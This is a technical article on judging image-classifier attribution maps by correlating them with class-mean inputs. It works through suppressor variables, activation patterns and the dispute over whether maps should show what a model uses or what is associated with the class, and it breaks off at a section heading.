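# Checking feature attributions against class-average inputs: what agreement shows and how the check fails

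## Attribution maps, class averages and the correlation check

A feature attribution method scores each part of a model's input by how much it mattered to the model's output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores form an attribution map the size of the image. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists saliency map, sensitivity map and pixel attribution map as other names for it. Engineers and scientists use these maps to learn whether a model relies on sensible evidence, such as diseased tissue in a scan rather than a marker in the corner.

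Attribution maps are hard to check because nobody knows the correct map for most trained networks. A strange-looking map may come from a fault in the model or in the attribution method, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Methods also disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

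One easy way to check an attribution map is to compare it with the average input of the class that the model predicted. A map for a handwritten 3 seems credible if it looks like an average 3, and a correlation coefficient measures the resemblance. This comparison has no settled name and is called the correlation check here. There seems to be no study devoted to it, but some papers use it for other purposes and so provide a little direct evidence of how it behaves. Anything more has to be inferred from general research on attribution methods and from examples small enough to calculate.

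### A small classifier

McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks*, applied the check first to artificial images that one can work through by hand, then to brain scans. Each artificial image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels and belongs to class A, B or C. Each class has a template, a black image with six bright squares of 3 × 3 pixels. One square belongs to that class alone, two are each shared with one other class, and three appear in every class. To make an image, they added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every pixel of the class's template.

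A classifier computes one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_A = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C))

Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. In a linear classifier, the logit for class A is a weighted sum of pixel values, z_A = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and wᵢ is its weight for class A.

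### From classifier to map

The simplest attribution map is the gradient,

gᵢ(x) = ∂z_A / ∂xᵢ,

which is the rate at which the logit rises as pixel i gets brighter. One can take the gradient of the probability instead, and Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, allow for either. *Saliency Maps* counts the gradient map among the first pixel attribution methods. Its original form, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), keeps only the absolute value, and for colour images the largest absolute value across the colour channels. For a linear classifier the gradient is just the weight wᵢ, the same for every image.

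Gradient times input multiplies the two, xᵢ · gᵢ(x), so a black pixel (value zero) always scores zero.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, starts from a baseline input x′, often a black image, and adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the output under study. The method uses an integral because a gradient can vanish where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Integrated Gradients assigns x the full 1, and in general its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

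Integrated Gradients attributions depend on the baseline. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that the baseline (0, 0) assigns one half to each feature, while the baseline (1, 0) assigns everything to x₂. Neither answer is wrong, because each compares the input with a different baseline. For a linear logit and a black baseline, Integrated Gradients equals gradient times input.

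Three other methods are common. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes Grad-CAM as weighting each feature map of a late convolutional layer by its average gradient, adding the weighted maps and keeping the positive part, which gives a coarse heatmap. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over all possible orders of adding the features.

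### Class averages

The class mean is the average of all inputs with a given label. The grand mean is the average over all classes. The class-mean difference is either a class mean minus the grand mean or one class mean minus another. In the artificial images the noise averages out, so the class mean of A is the template of A, and all three quantities can be found by counting.

| Pixels | Class mean of A | Grand mean | Class-mean difference |
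|---|---|---|---|
| Square of A alone | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |
| Squares A shares with B or with C | 1 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| Squares in all three classes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squares of B alone or C alone | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Square B shares with C | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three squares make up half of the bright area in the class mean, but they are bright in every image and so do not help identify the class. They cancel in the class-mean difference, which also has negative entries where brightness is evidence against A.

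These images are also convenient because the best classifier for them is known. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) show that for two classes with the same noise, the optimal linear weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference of the class means. When the noise is independent and equally strong in every pixel, the inverse matrix only rescales this difference, so the weights are proportional to it. With three classes, weights equal to the class-mean difference times a constant (here 4, or 1/0.5²) also make an optimal classifier.

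### The check as a procedure

In its general form the check has four steps.

1. Compute an attribution map for each test input, for the class that the model predicts.
2. To get one map per class, average the maps over the inputs of that class. This step is optional.
3. Correlate the map, pixel by pixel, with the class mean or the class-mean difference.
4. Read a high correlation as success.

Pearson's correlation is the usual score in step 3. With a for the map, m for the reference image and bars for averages over pixels,

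r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²).

Pearson's correlation does not change when a constant is added to either image or either is multiplied by a positive number, so it does not measure the overall level or size of the scores. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks. It also discards the sizes of the differences between pixel values, and lets a large, nearly blank background count as much as a few strong pixels. Cosine similarity, Σaᵢmᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σmᵢ²), ignores scale but not level. A map with the same score everywhere therefore has a cosine of 0.23 with the template of A, although it highlights no particular pixels, while its Pearson correlation is undefined. All three scores ignore how far apart pixels are, so a map with every square three pixels too far left does not score higher for being close.

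The choice between rank and Pearson correlation can change how the result is interpreted. When *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compared attribution maps from before and after scrambling a network's final layer, the rank correlation fell more steeply than Pearson's.

The choice of map and reference matters more. The next table gives Pearson correlations calculated, not measured experimentally, for the optimal linear classifier just described. The maps are averaged over images of class A so that the noise cancels.

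| Map for class A | With the class mean | With the class-mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients from the grand mean | 0.38 | 0.00 |

Every map in the table is a correct computation on the same classifier, yet the gradient correlates more strongly than gradient times input with one reference and less strongly with the other. The two maps with zero correlation score a pixel as positive whether class A is brighter or darker there than average, so the two halves of the class-mean difference cancel.

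The correlation can depend even on how the classifier is written. Suppose its weights for each class are 4 times the class mean, without the subtraction. All three logits then shift by the same amount, so no probability changes, but the correlation between the logit's gradient and the class mean rises from 0.48 to 1.00. McClure and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the gradient of the probability.

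In their version of the check, McClure and colleagues take the class-mean difference as the "ground truth", correlate it with the map of each test image, and average the correlations. They trained a linear model and small neural networks that all classified every test image correctly, but the scores still differed. The plain network's gradients scored above the linear model's, and gradient times input scored lowest of all the methods. They attribute this low score to the loss of negative gradients wherever the class template is dark. The same loss lowers the score for gradient times input to 0.72 in the table. They treat a higher correlation as better interpretability, which is natural when comparing two methods on one network but less clear when the networks differ, since two networks with equal accuracy may rely on different pixels.

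### Use and class association

A model uses a feature if changing that feature, with the others held fixed, can change the model's output. A feature has a class association if its distribution in the data differs between classes. We find use by intervening on the model's inputs, but we can measure class association from the data alone.

Attribution maps are meant to show which features a model uses. One of the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues adopt requires a feature to score zero if the output does not depend on it, though LRP can break this rule, according to Sarpong and Commey. Class means and the differences between them can be computed without the model. The correlation check therefore compares a claim about which features the model uses with a measure of which features are associated with the class, and a model can ignore an associated feature or use one that is not associated.

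| | Associated with the class | Not associated |
|---|---|---|
| **Used** | The square of A alone, in the optimal classifier | A background pixel that registers the lighting, which a model subtracts to see the squares better (a suppressor variable) |
| **Not used** | The squares that two classes share, in a classifier with weights only on the single-class squares | The squares in all three classes, in the optimal classifier |

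Real photographs provide good evidence for the upper left cell. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs after placing a watermark on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. They measured performance as the probability that a network ranks a random dog image above a random cat image. The networks scored 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance and 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the equal mix scored 0.89 on both. The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows, without any attribution map, that the networks trained on the imbalanced images used the watermark.

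The lower left cell causes the most trouble for the check. For class A, the classifier in that cell might put a weight of 2/3 on A's own square and −1/3 on those of B and C. It would ignore the squares that two classes share but still misclassify only about two images in 100,000, so its accuracy would hardly reveal this. Its gradient shows exactly what it uses and has a correlation of 0.71 with the class-mean difference. A map that wrongly highlighted the shared squares too, in the right proportions, would score 1.00, so the check would rank the false map above the true one.

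Something similar can happen in trained networks. In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021), some models relied mainly on the features of one class. Maps for the other class still fell on the expected regions and looked valid, but a second measure of the maps did not confirm that those regions mattered to the prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds more generally that models with equivalent predictions can have different attributions, especially when the models are of different kinds, such as a tree ensemble and a linear model. That evidence is indirect because it comes from attributions rather than interventions, but it agrees with the calculation's result that the data alone do not determine which of the available features a model uses.

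### The case for the check

The check still has a sensible argument behind it. A classifier that beats chance on new data must use some difference between the classes. McClure and colleagues reason similarly that any asymmetry in activation between classes is information a model can use. A map of what a competent model uses should therefore overlap with a map of where the classes differ. In the artificial images, the overlap is perfect if the classifier is optimal, the attribution map is the gradient and the reference is the class-mean difference.

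Random noise should not resemble a class mean. For a map of 1,024 independent random values, the correlation with any fixed image has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a correlation of 0.5 is very unlikely to arise by chance. The check needs no retraining, unlike tests that delete the top-scoring pixels and train the model again, and nobody has to mark the correct regions on each image. It can also reveal mistakes. If the maps for class A match the mean of class B, someone has probably mixed up the labels or the sign.

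This argument is incomplete, though, because a competent model must use some difference between the classes, but not necessarily the one in question. Class means show every difference that affects average brightness, whether or not the model uses it, and they miss differences that don't affect the averages. For example, one of the benchmark tasks in the whitening study by Clark and colleagues adds or subtracts two shapes, a T and an L, on a noisy background. The shapes have the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other. If the two versions within each class are equally common, the shapes cancel in both class means and the class-mean difference is zero everywhere. A model can still learn the task by comparing the two signs, but a map that accurately showed how it does so could not score well on the check.

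## Features that differ between classes and features the model uses

In the artificial images of McClure and colleagues, the optimal classifier's weights match the class-mean difference exactly, because the noise is independent and equally strong in every pixel. In photographs and scans, neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together, so the optimal weights and the class-mean difference can point in quite different directions. The papers on this problem do not include the correlation check itself, so the scores below are calculations on small examples.

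### The best linear classifier

Suppose that the inputs of classes 1 and 0 follow Gaussian distributions with means μ₁ and μ₀. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The log density of an input x in class k is

log p(x | k) = −½ (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μₖ) + constant.

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class 1 are the difference between the two log densities plus a constant for how common each class is. The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x is the same for both classes and cancels, which leaves a linear function:

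log-odds = wᵀx + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

When Σ is a variance σ² times the identity matrix, as in the artificial images, w is the class-mean difference divided by σ². Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) reach the same conclusion with a different argument in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. They argue that no choice of weights can cancel unstructured noise, so the smallest weight vector that recovers the signal points along the signal.

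When noise is correlated across pixels, a classifier can use one pixel to cancel some of the noise in another. Take two pixels with noise variance 1, noise correlation ρ, and a class-mean difference of (2, 1). The formula gives weights proportional to (2 − ρ, 1 − 2ρ). At ρ = 0 these are (2, 1), the same as the class-mean difference. At ρ = 0.5 they are (1.5, 0), so the best possible classifier ignores the second pixel even though it is brighter on average in class 1. At ρ = 0.8 they are (1.2, −0.6), so a brighter second pixel lowers the score for class 1, and the cosine similarity between the weights and the class-mean difference is 0.60.

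In general, Σ⁻¹ divides each component of the class-mean difference by the variance of the noise in that direction. Noise in photographs often changes the brightness of whole regions, so an optimal linear classifier gives less weight to broad differences and more to fine ones. The cosine between its weights and the class-mean difference can't be negative, but it can come close to zero. If the noisiest direction has 100 times the variance of the quietest, the cosine can be as low as 0.20.

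### A feature that only cancels noise

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let d be independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. A model receives two features:

x₁ = y + 3d, x₂ = d.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a similar case in which one sensor picks up a brain response mixed with a strong heartbeat and another sensor picks up only the heartbeat. On its own, x₁ predicts the label correctly 63% of the time, and x₂ does no better than guessing. Together they predict it perfectly, because x₁ − 3x₂ = y. The optimal weights are therefore (1, −3). (Σ has no inverse here because both features share a single source of noise. Adding a little independent noise to each and letting it shrink to zero gives the same weights.)

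x₂ is a suppressor variable. It averages zero in both classes, while x₁ averages 1 in one and −1 in the other, so the class-mean difference is (2, 0). Pearson's correlation isn't useful here because with only two features it can only be 1 or −1. The cosine is 2/(2√10) = 0.32. If the two features are pixels in a 1,024-pixel image and the other pixels have no weight and no class difference, Pearson's correlation is also 0.32.

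The map (1, −3) nevertheless describes the model exactly. Raising x₂ by 1 with x₁ fixed lowers the output by 3. The false map (1, 0), which gives x₂ no credit, would score a cosine of 1.00. The true map's score falls as the noise gets stronger. With x₁ = y + 10d, the model is still perfect but the cosine is 0.10.

A suppressor's weight need not be negative, either. Haufe and colleagues construct two overlapping Gaussian classes in which the first feature has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the second has 0.04. The best classifier gives the second feature twice the weight of the first, with the same sign, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

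### Two copies of the same evidence

A linear classifier with three features gives a simpler example than the classifier that ignored the shared squares. Features x₁ and x₂ both equal the class label y, and x₃ is unrelated noise. The class-mean difference is (2, 2, 0), and the weights (a, 1 − a, 0) classify perfectly for any a.

If the model reads only x₁, the true attribution map is (1, 0, 0), which has a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with the class-mean difference. The false map (1, 1, 0) has a correlation of 1.00. A model with weights (2, −1, 0) is just as accurate, but its true map has a correlation of 0.19.

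The training method partly determines which of these models we get. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, point out that Lasso regression, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, tends to pick a few features from a correlated group. Elastic Net adds a penalty on the squared weights and spreads the weight across the group. The correlation check would tend to score the Elastic Net model higher, even if the attribution maps for both models were exact.

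### A difference that the averages miss

Class means can also miss the difference between two classes altogether, as with the images of a T and an L. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a smaller example that includes a suppressor. It has three independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, s₁, s₂ and d, and the model receives

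x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d, with y = sign(s₁s₂).

The label is +1 when s₁ and s₂ have the same sign and −1 when they differ. A model can recover the label exactly from the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. The suppressor is x₃.

Flipping the signs of both s₁ and s₂ doesn't change the label, so positive and negative values are equally common within each class. All three features average zero in both classes. The class-mean difference is therefore (0, 0, 0), and its correlation with any map is undefined.

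In a finite dataset, the difference would not be exactly zero. With the 2,500 samples that Gjølbye and colleagues draw, chance would leave a difference of roughly 0.05 per feature if d has variance 1. Correlation ignores scale, so the check would still return a correlation that a careless user could mistake for a meaningful result.

Averaging the maps over a class causes the same cancellation. The gradient of s₁s₂ with respect to the three features is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), which changes sign when s₁ and s₂ both do, so its class average is zero. The gradient for a single input is informative. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −0.5, it is (−0.5, 1, 1.5), with the largest score on the suppressor.

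### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues wanted to know where in the brain a signal is present, which classifier weights cannot show. They warn that a surgeon who relied on the weights could cut the wrong tissue. To address this, they distinguish backward models from forward models. A backward model, such as a classifier, computes the signal from the data, and they call its weights a filter. A forward model describes how the data arise from the signal, and its coefficients form an activation pattern.

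For a linear classifier we can compute the activation pattern from the filter. Let ŝ = wᵀx be the classifier's output, and write each feature as a multiple of ŝ plus a remainder that has no correlation with ŝ. The multiples are

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ), or aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ).

Here Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, with both classes combined. A feature gets a high score if it rises and falls with the model's output, whether or not the model uses it.

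In the heartbeat example, x₁ has variance 10, x₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 3. So

Σₓw = (10 × 1 − 3 × 3, 3 × 1 − 1 × 3) = (1, 0),

which is parallel to the class-mean difference. We need the pooled covariance for this. The covariance within each class would give (0, 0), because the classifier removes the noise completely and its output doesn't vary within a class.

The match is not special to this example. Write δ for μ₁ − μ₀ and p₁ and p₀ for the shares of the two classes in the data. The pooled covariance is then Σₓ = Σ + p₁p₀δδᵀ, and for the optimal weights w = Σ⁻¹δ,

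Σₓw = (1 + p₁p₀ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) δ.

The bracket is a positive number, so the activation pattern of the best linear classifier is always parallel to the class-mean difference, regardless of how the noise is correlated. The correlation check on activation patterns will therefore give a score near 1 for a nearly optimal linear classifier. We can conclude from that score that the classifier works well, but we learn little about which features it uses.

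In the example with two copies, the model that reads only x₁ has the activation pattern (1, 1, 0), because x₂ rises and falls with the output just as x₁ does.

| Example | Class-mean difference | Weights or gradient | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat (suppressor) | (2, 0) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) |
| Two copies, model reads x₁ | (2, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Sign of a product | (0, 0, 0) | (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂) | (0, 0, 0) |

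Brain-imaging researchers use the formula. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to the weights of support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* applies it to a model that predicts age, and stresses that the covariance is with the predicted age, not the actual age. Using the predicted age ties the pattern to the model, but when the predictions are good, the two covariances will be close. Haufe and colleagues note that for ordinary least squares, replacing the prediction with the true label leaves the covariance unchanged.

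### What attribution methods return for linear models

On a linear model, most attribution methods behave like filters. Kindermans and colleagues show that DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation return the weights w, as the gradient does. Both methods are variants of the gradient that handle a network's rectifiers (the units that set negative values to zero) differently. The basic rule of LRP returns the weights times the input. Since the input is a signal s plus a distractor d, this map is w ⊙ s + w ⊙ d, where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. The distractor's contributions cancel when the model adds them up, but they stay visible in the map. Kindermans and colleagues blame them for the noisy look of LRP maps made with this rule.

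In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derive formulas for many more methods. Their data have two features and a label y of +1 or −1. The first feature is y plus noise with standard deviation s₁, the second is only noise with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have correlation c. The optimal weights, scaled to length 1, are (α, −αk), where k = cs₁/s₂ and α = 1/√(1 + k²). The heartbeat example is the case with s₁ = 3, s₂ = 1 and c = 1.

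| Method | Informative feature x₁ | Suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | α | −αk |
| Shapley values, averaging over each feature separately | αx₁ | −αkx₂ |
| Integrated Gradients from baseline x′ | α(x₁ − x₁′) | −αk(x₂ − x₂′) |
| Change that reaches the nearest point of the decision boundary | −αf(x) | αkf(x) |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 2α + 2α²c²s₁² | 2α²c²s₁² |
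| Activation pattern (unscaled) | α(1 + s₁²(1 − c²)) | 0 |

The entries for Integrated Gradients, the decision boundary and the activation pattern differ from the published formulas because those formulas don't follow from the paper's definitions. The corrections don't change which methods give the suppressor a score of zero for every input.

The cosine between the gradient and the class-mean difference equals α. In one setting that Wilming and colleagues plot (c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5), α is 0.70 and the suppressor has slightly more weight than the informative feature. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, gives scores roughly proportional to the gradient, so it has the same problem.

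A few other methods give the suppressor zero. One, FIRM, measures how much the average output varies with the value of a feature. Like the activation pattern, these methods use the correlations in the data. They give zero because the best classifier subtracts just enough of x₂ to make its output uncorrelated with x₂. Methods based on how the model computes its output don't give zero, because the weight on x₂ is large.

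### Patterns for nonlinear networks

Kindermans and colleagues extended activation patterns to deep networks. For each neuron, they estimate a pattern from the inputs that switch the neuron on. PatternNet runs the usual backward pass for computing a gradient, but uses these patterns in place of the weights. PatternAttribution replaces the weights with the elementwise product of the weights and the patterns. In the heartbeat example, this product is (1 × 1, −3 × 0) = (1, 0), so the suppressor gets zero attribution.

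An experiment on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, tested whether the problem arises in real networks. For each neuron, an estimate of the signal was subtracted from the input, and a linear formula was used to predict the neuron's output from what remained. If the estimate is good, this prediction should be poor. Estimates based on the weights removed some of the information in the first layer, but in higher layers they did hardly better than random directions. Estimates based on learned patterns removed much more. This suggests that much of what the weights do in a trained network is cancel distractors. However, the experiment measured single neurons, so it is only indirect evidence about how a whole network's gradient would compare with a class mean.

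They also replaced patches of each image with their average colour, starting with the highest-scoring patches in a map, and tracked the network's confidence in its original prediction. Confidence fell fastest with PatternAttribution. A version with the simple linear pattern of Haufe and colleagues did poorly, so a pattern that suits a linear model doesn't work for a deep network without changes.

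*When Explanations Lie* (2019) finds that the product of the matrices in PatternNet's backward pass tends toward a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map, so the map would hardly depend on the class being explained. The paper could not prove this convergence for PatternAttribution.

PatternLocal, the method of Gjølbye and colleagues, first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near a single input, as LIME does. It then regresses each feature on the linear model's output over training examples, giving more weight to those near the input. For the sign-of-a-product example, Gjølbye and colleagues derive a map proportional to (s₂, s₁, 0), which sets the suppressor's score to zero and keeps the other two scores.

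That derivation assumes that the features have the same covariance near the input as in the whole dataset, which holds only if the neighbourhood is wide. Suppose instead that d has variance 1 and that the weights of the training examples follow a Gaussian curve with standard deviation 1. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −0.5, the map is then proportional to (−0.125, 0.375, 0.25), and the suppressor's score is two-thirds of the largest. How much PatternLocal reduces the suppressor's score therefore depends on the width chosen for the neighbourhood. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the map approaches the gradient, so PatternLocal loses its advantage when the explanation is most local.

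The method did well on synthetic images with known answers, clearly beating the other methods on most of the nonlinear tasks. It did worse on brain scans with artificial lesions. Error there measured how far the scores lay from the true lesions, and the method's was 0.166, compared with 0.101 for Integrated Gradients. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that many small scores across the image inflated the method's error.

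### The dispute over what a map should show

Whether the map (1, −3) in the heartbeat example is a good explanation depends on what explanations are for, and researchers disagree about that. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a class association. An attribution method meets this requirement, which they call the statistical association property, if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are statistically dependent on the label. The gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and the usual Shapley values all lack this property.

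Their main argument is that people may misread the maps. A radiologist who sees a cancer model highlight a patch of tissue will assume that the patch is related to cancer. If the patch is a suppressor, the radiologist may reject a sound model or start to believe in a false sign of disease. Haufe and colleagues also give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and a map that highlights age could lead researchers to pursue a nonexistent link between age and the disease.

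The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should show which features the model uses. If the second sensor in the heartbeat example fails and always reads zero, accuracy drops from 100% to 63%. An engineer with the map (1, −3) would know that the system depends on that sensor, while an engineer with the map (1, 0) would think it was safe to remove. Haufe and colleagues criticise tests that delete features and measure the loss of accuracy, because such tests give better scores to maps that highlight suppressors. But an engineer who needs to know which sensors the system depends on is right to prefer those maps.

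Part of the disagreement is about what it means to change a feature. If we change only the second sensor's reading, the output changes by 3 for each unit. If we change the heartbeat itself, both sensors respond and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues have this second kind of change in mind when they question whether a model that corrects for a variable really "uses" it. Our definition of use holds the other features fixed, so it concerns the first kind.

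The statistical association property also has a technical problem, because it is defined for one feature at a time. In the sign-of-a-product example, x₁ alone is independent of the label, since s₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever x₁ is. The same is true of x₂. Under a strict reading, none of the three features should get a score, although together they determine the label. PatternLocal therefore violates the property by giving scores to x₁ and x₂. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers single features and that nonlinear problems need more work. A definition for sets of features might distinguish the suppressor, because x₁ and x₂ together carry information about the label, while x₃ paired with either of them carries none.

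Even someone who accepts the property has no reason to require a high score on the correlation check. A map satisfies the property if it gives no credit to features without a class association, even if it also gives none to some features that have one. In the example with two copies, the map (1, 0, 0) satisfies the property but scores only 0.50.

There is a related dispute about Shapley values, which require a rule for filling in the features that are not yet present. One option is to fill them in independently of the known features, which gives credit only to features that the model reads. Another is to use values that are likely given the known features, which spreads credit to correlated features that the model may never read. Chen and colleagues call the first result true to the model and the second true to the data, and argue that the right choice depends on the application.

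They support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model on records from a lending site to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and reset the top ones to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that was true to the model. This is nearly inevitable for a linear model, because that ranking starts with the features that change the output most when reset. The test still fits the purpose, because a rejected applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision.

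The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, and the ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40 genes than the usual Shapley values did. A biologist looking for genes to test doesn't particularly care which of several correlated genes the Lasso selected. The usual Shapley values worked about as well when Chen and colleagues used Elastic Net instead, which took seconds to train, while the ranking that was true to the data took six hours to compute.

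Attributions can be true to the data in this sense without having the statistical association property. In the heartbeat example, the Shapley values that Chen and colleagues call true to the data still assign the suppressor about 45% of the credit on average. These values address redundant features, the problem in the gene experiment, but not suppressors.

Later work has not settled which rule to use. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a third, which fills in the other features according to what would happen to them if someone set the known ones to their values. If a common cause produces the correlation, as when one heartbeat reaches two sensors, this gives the same result as filling in the features independently, so the suppressor keeps its credit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two original rules controversial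 and reports results for both.

The choice of map should depend on the decision it will inform. Someone who wants to find a faulty input, predict what happens when a sensor breaks or tell an applicant how to change a model's decision needs a map of the features the model uses, including suppressors. Someone who wants to learn about a disease or a brain function needs a map of the features associated with it, and could often get one from the data without a classifier. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs has a different need from a doctor, and that no single explanation can serve everyone.

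Some questions require both a map of the features that differ between classes and a map of the features the model uses. Suppose a regulator finds that a hiring model puts weight on applicants' sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance directly, or to correct for another feature, such as a test score that runs lower for one sex at the same level of ability. The map of use shows weight on sex in either case, so to tell the two apart, the regulator also needs to know how sex, test score and job performance are related in the data.

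## How much a high correlation is worth

Even with a well-chosen reference image, a high score is hard to define. A correlation of 0.60 would be impressive if unrelated maps scored about zero, but maps made without the model, or for the wrong class, can score far above zero. Values below without a source are calculations.

### A ten-pixel example

Take two classes of ten-pixel images. Four pixels are blank in both classes, and four form a stroke of value 8 that both classes share. The last two pixels are (8, 0) in class A and (0, 8) in class B. The class means are

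A = (0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 0)

B = (0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, 8, 8, 0, 8).

Both have an average of 4, so every pixel lies either 4 above it or 4 below. The two class means deviate in the same direction at eight pixels and in opposite directions at two, which gives

r = (8 × 16 − 2 × 16) / (10 × 16) = 0.60.

A map identical to the mean of B would therefore score 0.60 against the mean of A, even though it is wrong at both pixels that distinguish the classes.

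The grand mean is (0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, 8, 8, 4, 4). Subtracting it leaves 4 and −4 in the last two pixels for class A, −4 and 4 for class B, and zeros everywhere else. The correlation between the two classes is now −1.00.

The next table compares several possible maps for class A. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every pixel, the optimal classifier has weights of 1 and −1 on the last two pixels and 0 on the rest.

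| Map | With the mean of A | With the mean of B | With the mean of A minus the grand mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the optimal classifier | 0.45 | −0.45 | 1.00 |
| Absolute values of those weights | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shared stroke only | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Mean of B | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| Mean of A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The true map correlates less strongly with the mean of A than the mean of the wrong class and the shared stroke do. Subtracting the grand mean gives the true map the highest correlation of the three.

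Any two class means become exact opposites once their average is subtracted from each, so the −1.00 is not a finding about these two classes in particular. With ten equally distinct classes, the correlation between any two after subtraction is −0.11. A score of zero is therefore not quite neutral, especially when there are few classes.

### What raises the score

Blank pixels can raise the correlation substantially. Without the four blank pixels, the correlation between the two class means is −0.20 instead of 0.60. With 90 more of them, as in an image with a wide black border, it is 0.79. The stroke and the distinguishing pixels are the same in all three cases. Cropping the border helps, but an attribution method can also create blank areas, as Grad-CAM does when it sets the negative values in its map to zero. Similarly, *TopoLM* (2024) avoids thresholded maps when measuring how strongly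 similar values cluster in brain scans and in the layers of a language model, because thresholding leaves connected patches of zeros that make a map appear more clustered than it is.

Taking absolute values after subtracting the grand mean turns (4, −4) and (−4, 4) into the same pair, (4, 4). The correlation between the classes rises from −1.00 to 1.00, so the check can no longer distinguish a map for A from a map for B.

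Blurring removes fine differences and keeps the broad layout. If we replace each pair of neighbouring pixels in the example with its average, both class means have a value of 4 in the last two pixels. The two means are then identical, and their correlation rises from 0.60 to 1.00.

Averaging maps over many inputs raises the score too. Suppose each map is a common pattern plus independent noise, and the noise has q times the variance of the pattern. If the pattern alone would have a correlation of r with the reference image, the average of n maps has a correlation of about

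r / √(1 + q/n).

With r = 0.60 and q = 9, a single map scores 0.19 and the average of 100 maps scores 0.57. The increase is the same whether the common pattern is right or wrong, so scores for averaged maps aren't comparable with scores for single maps. For the same reason, McClure and colleagues' average of per-image correlations is a different quantity from the correlation of an average map.

### Why ordinary p-values are too small

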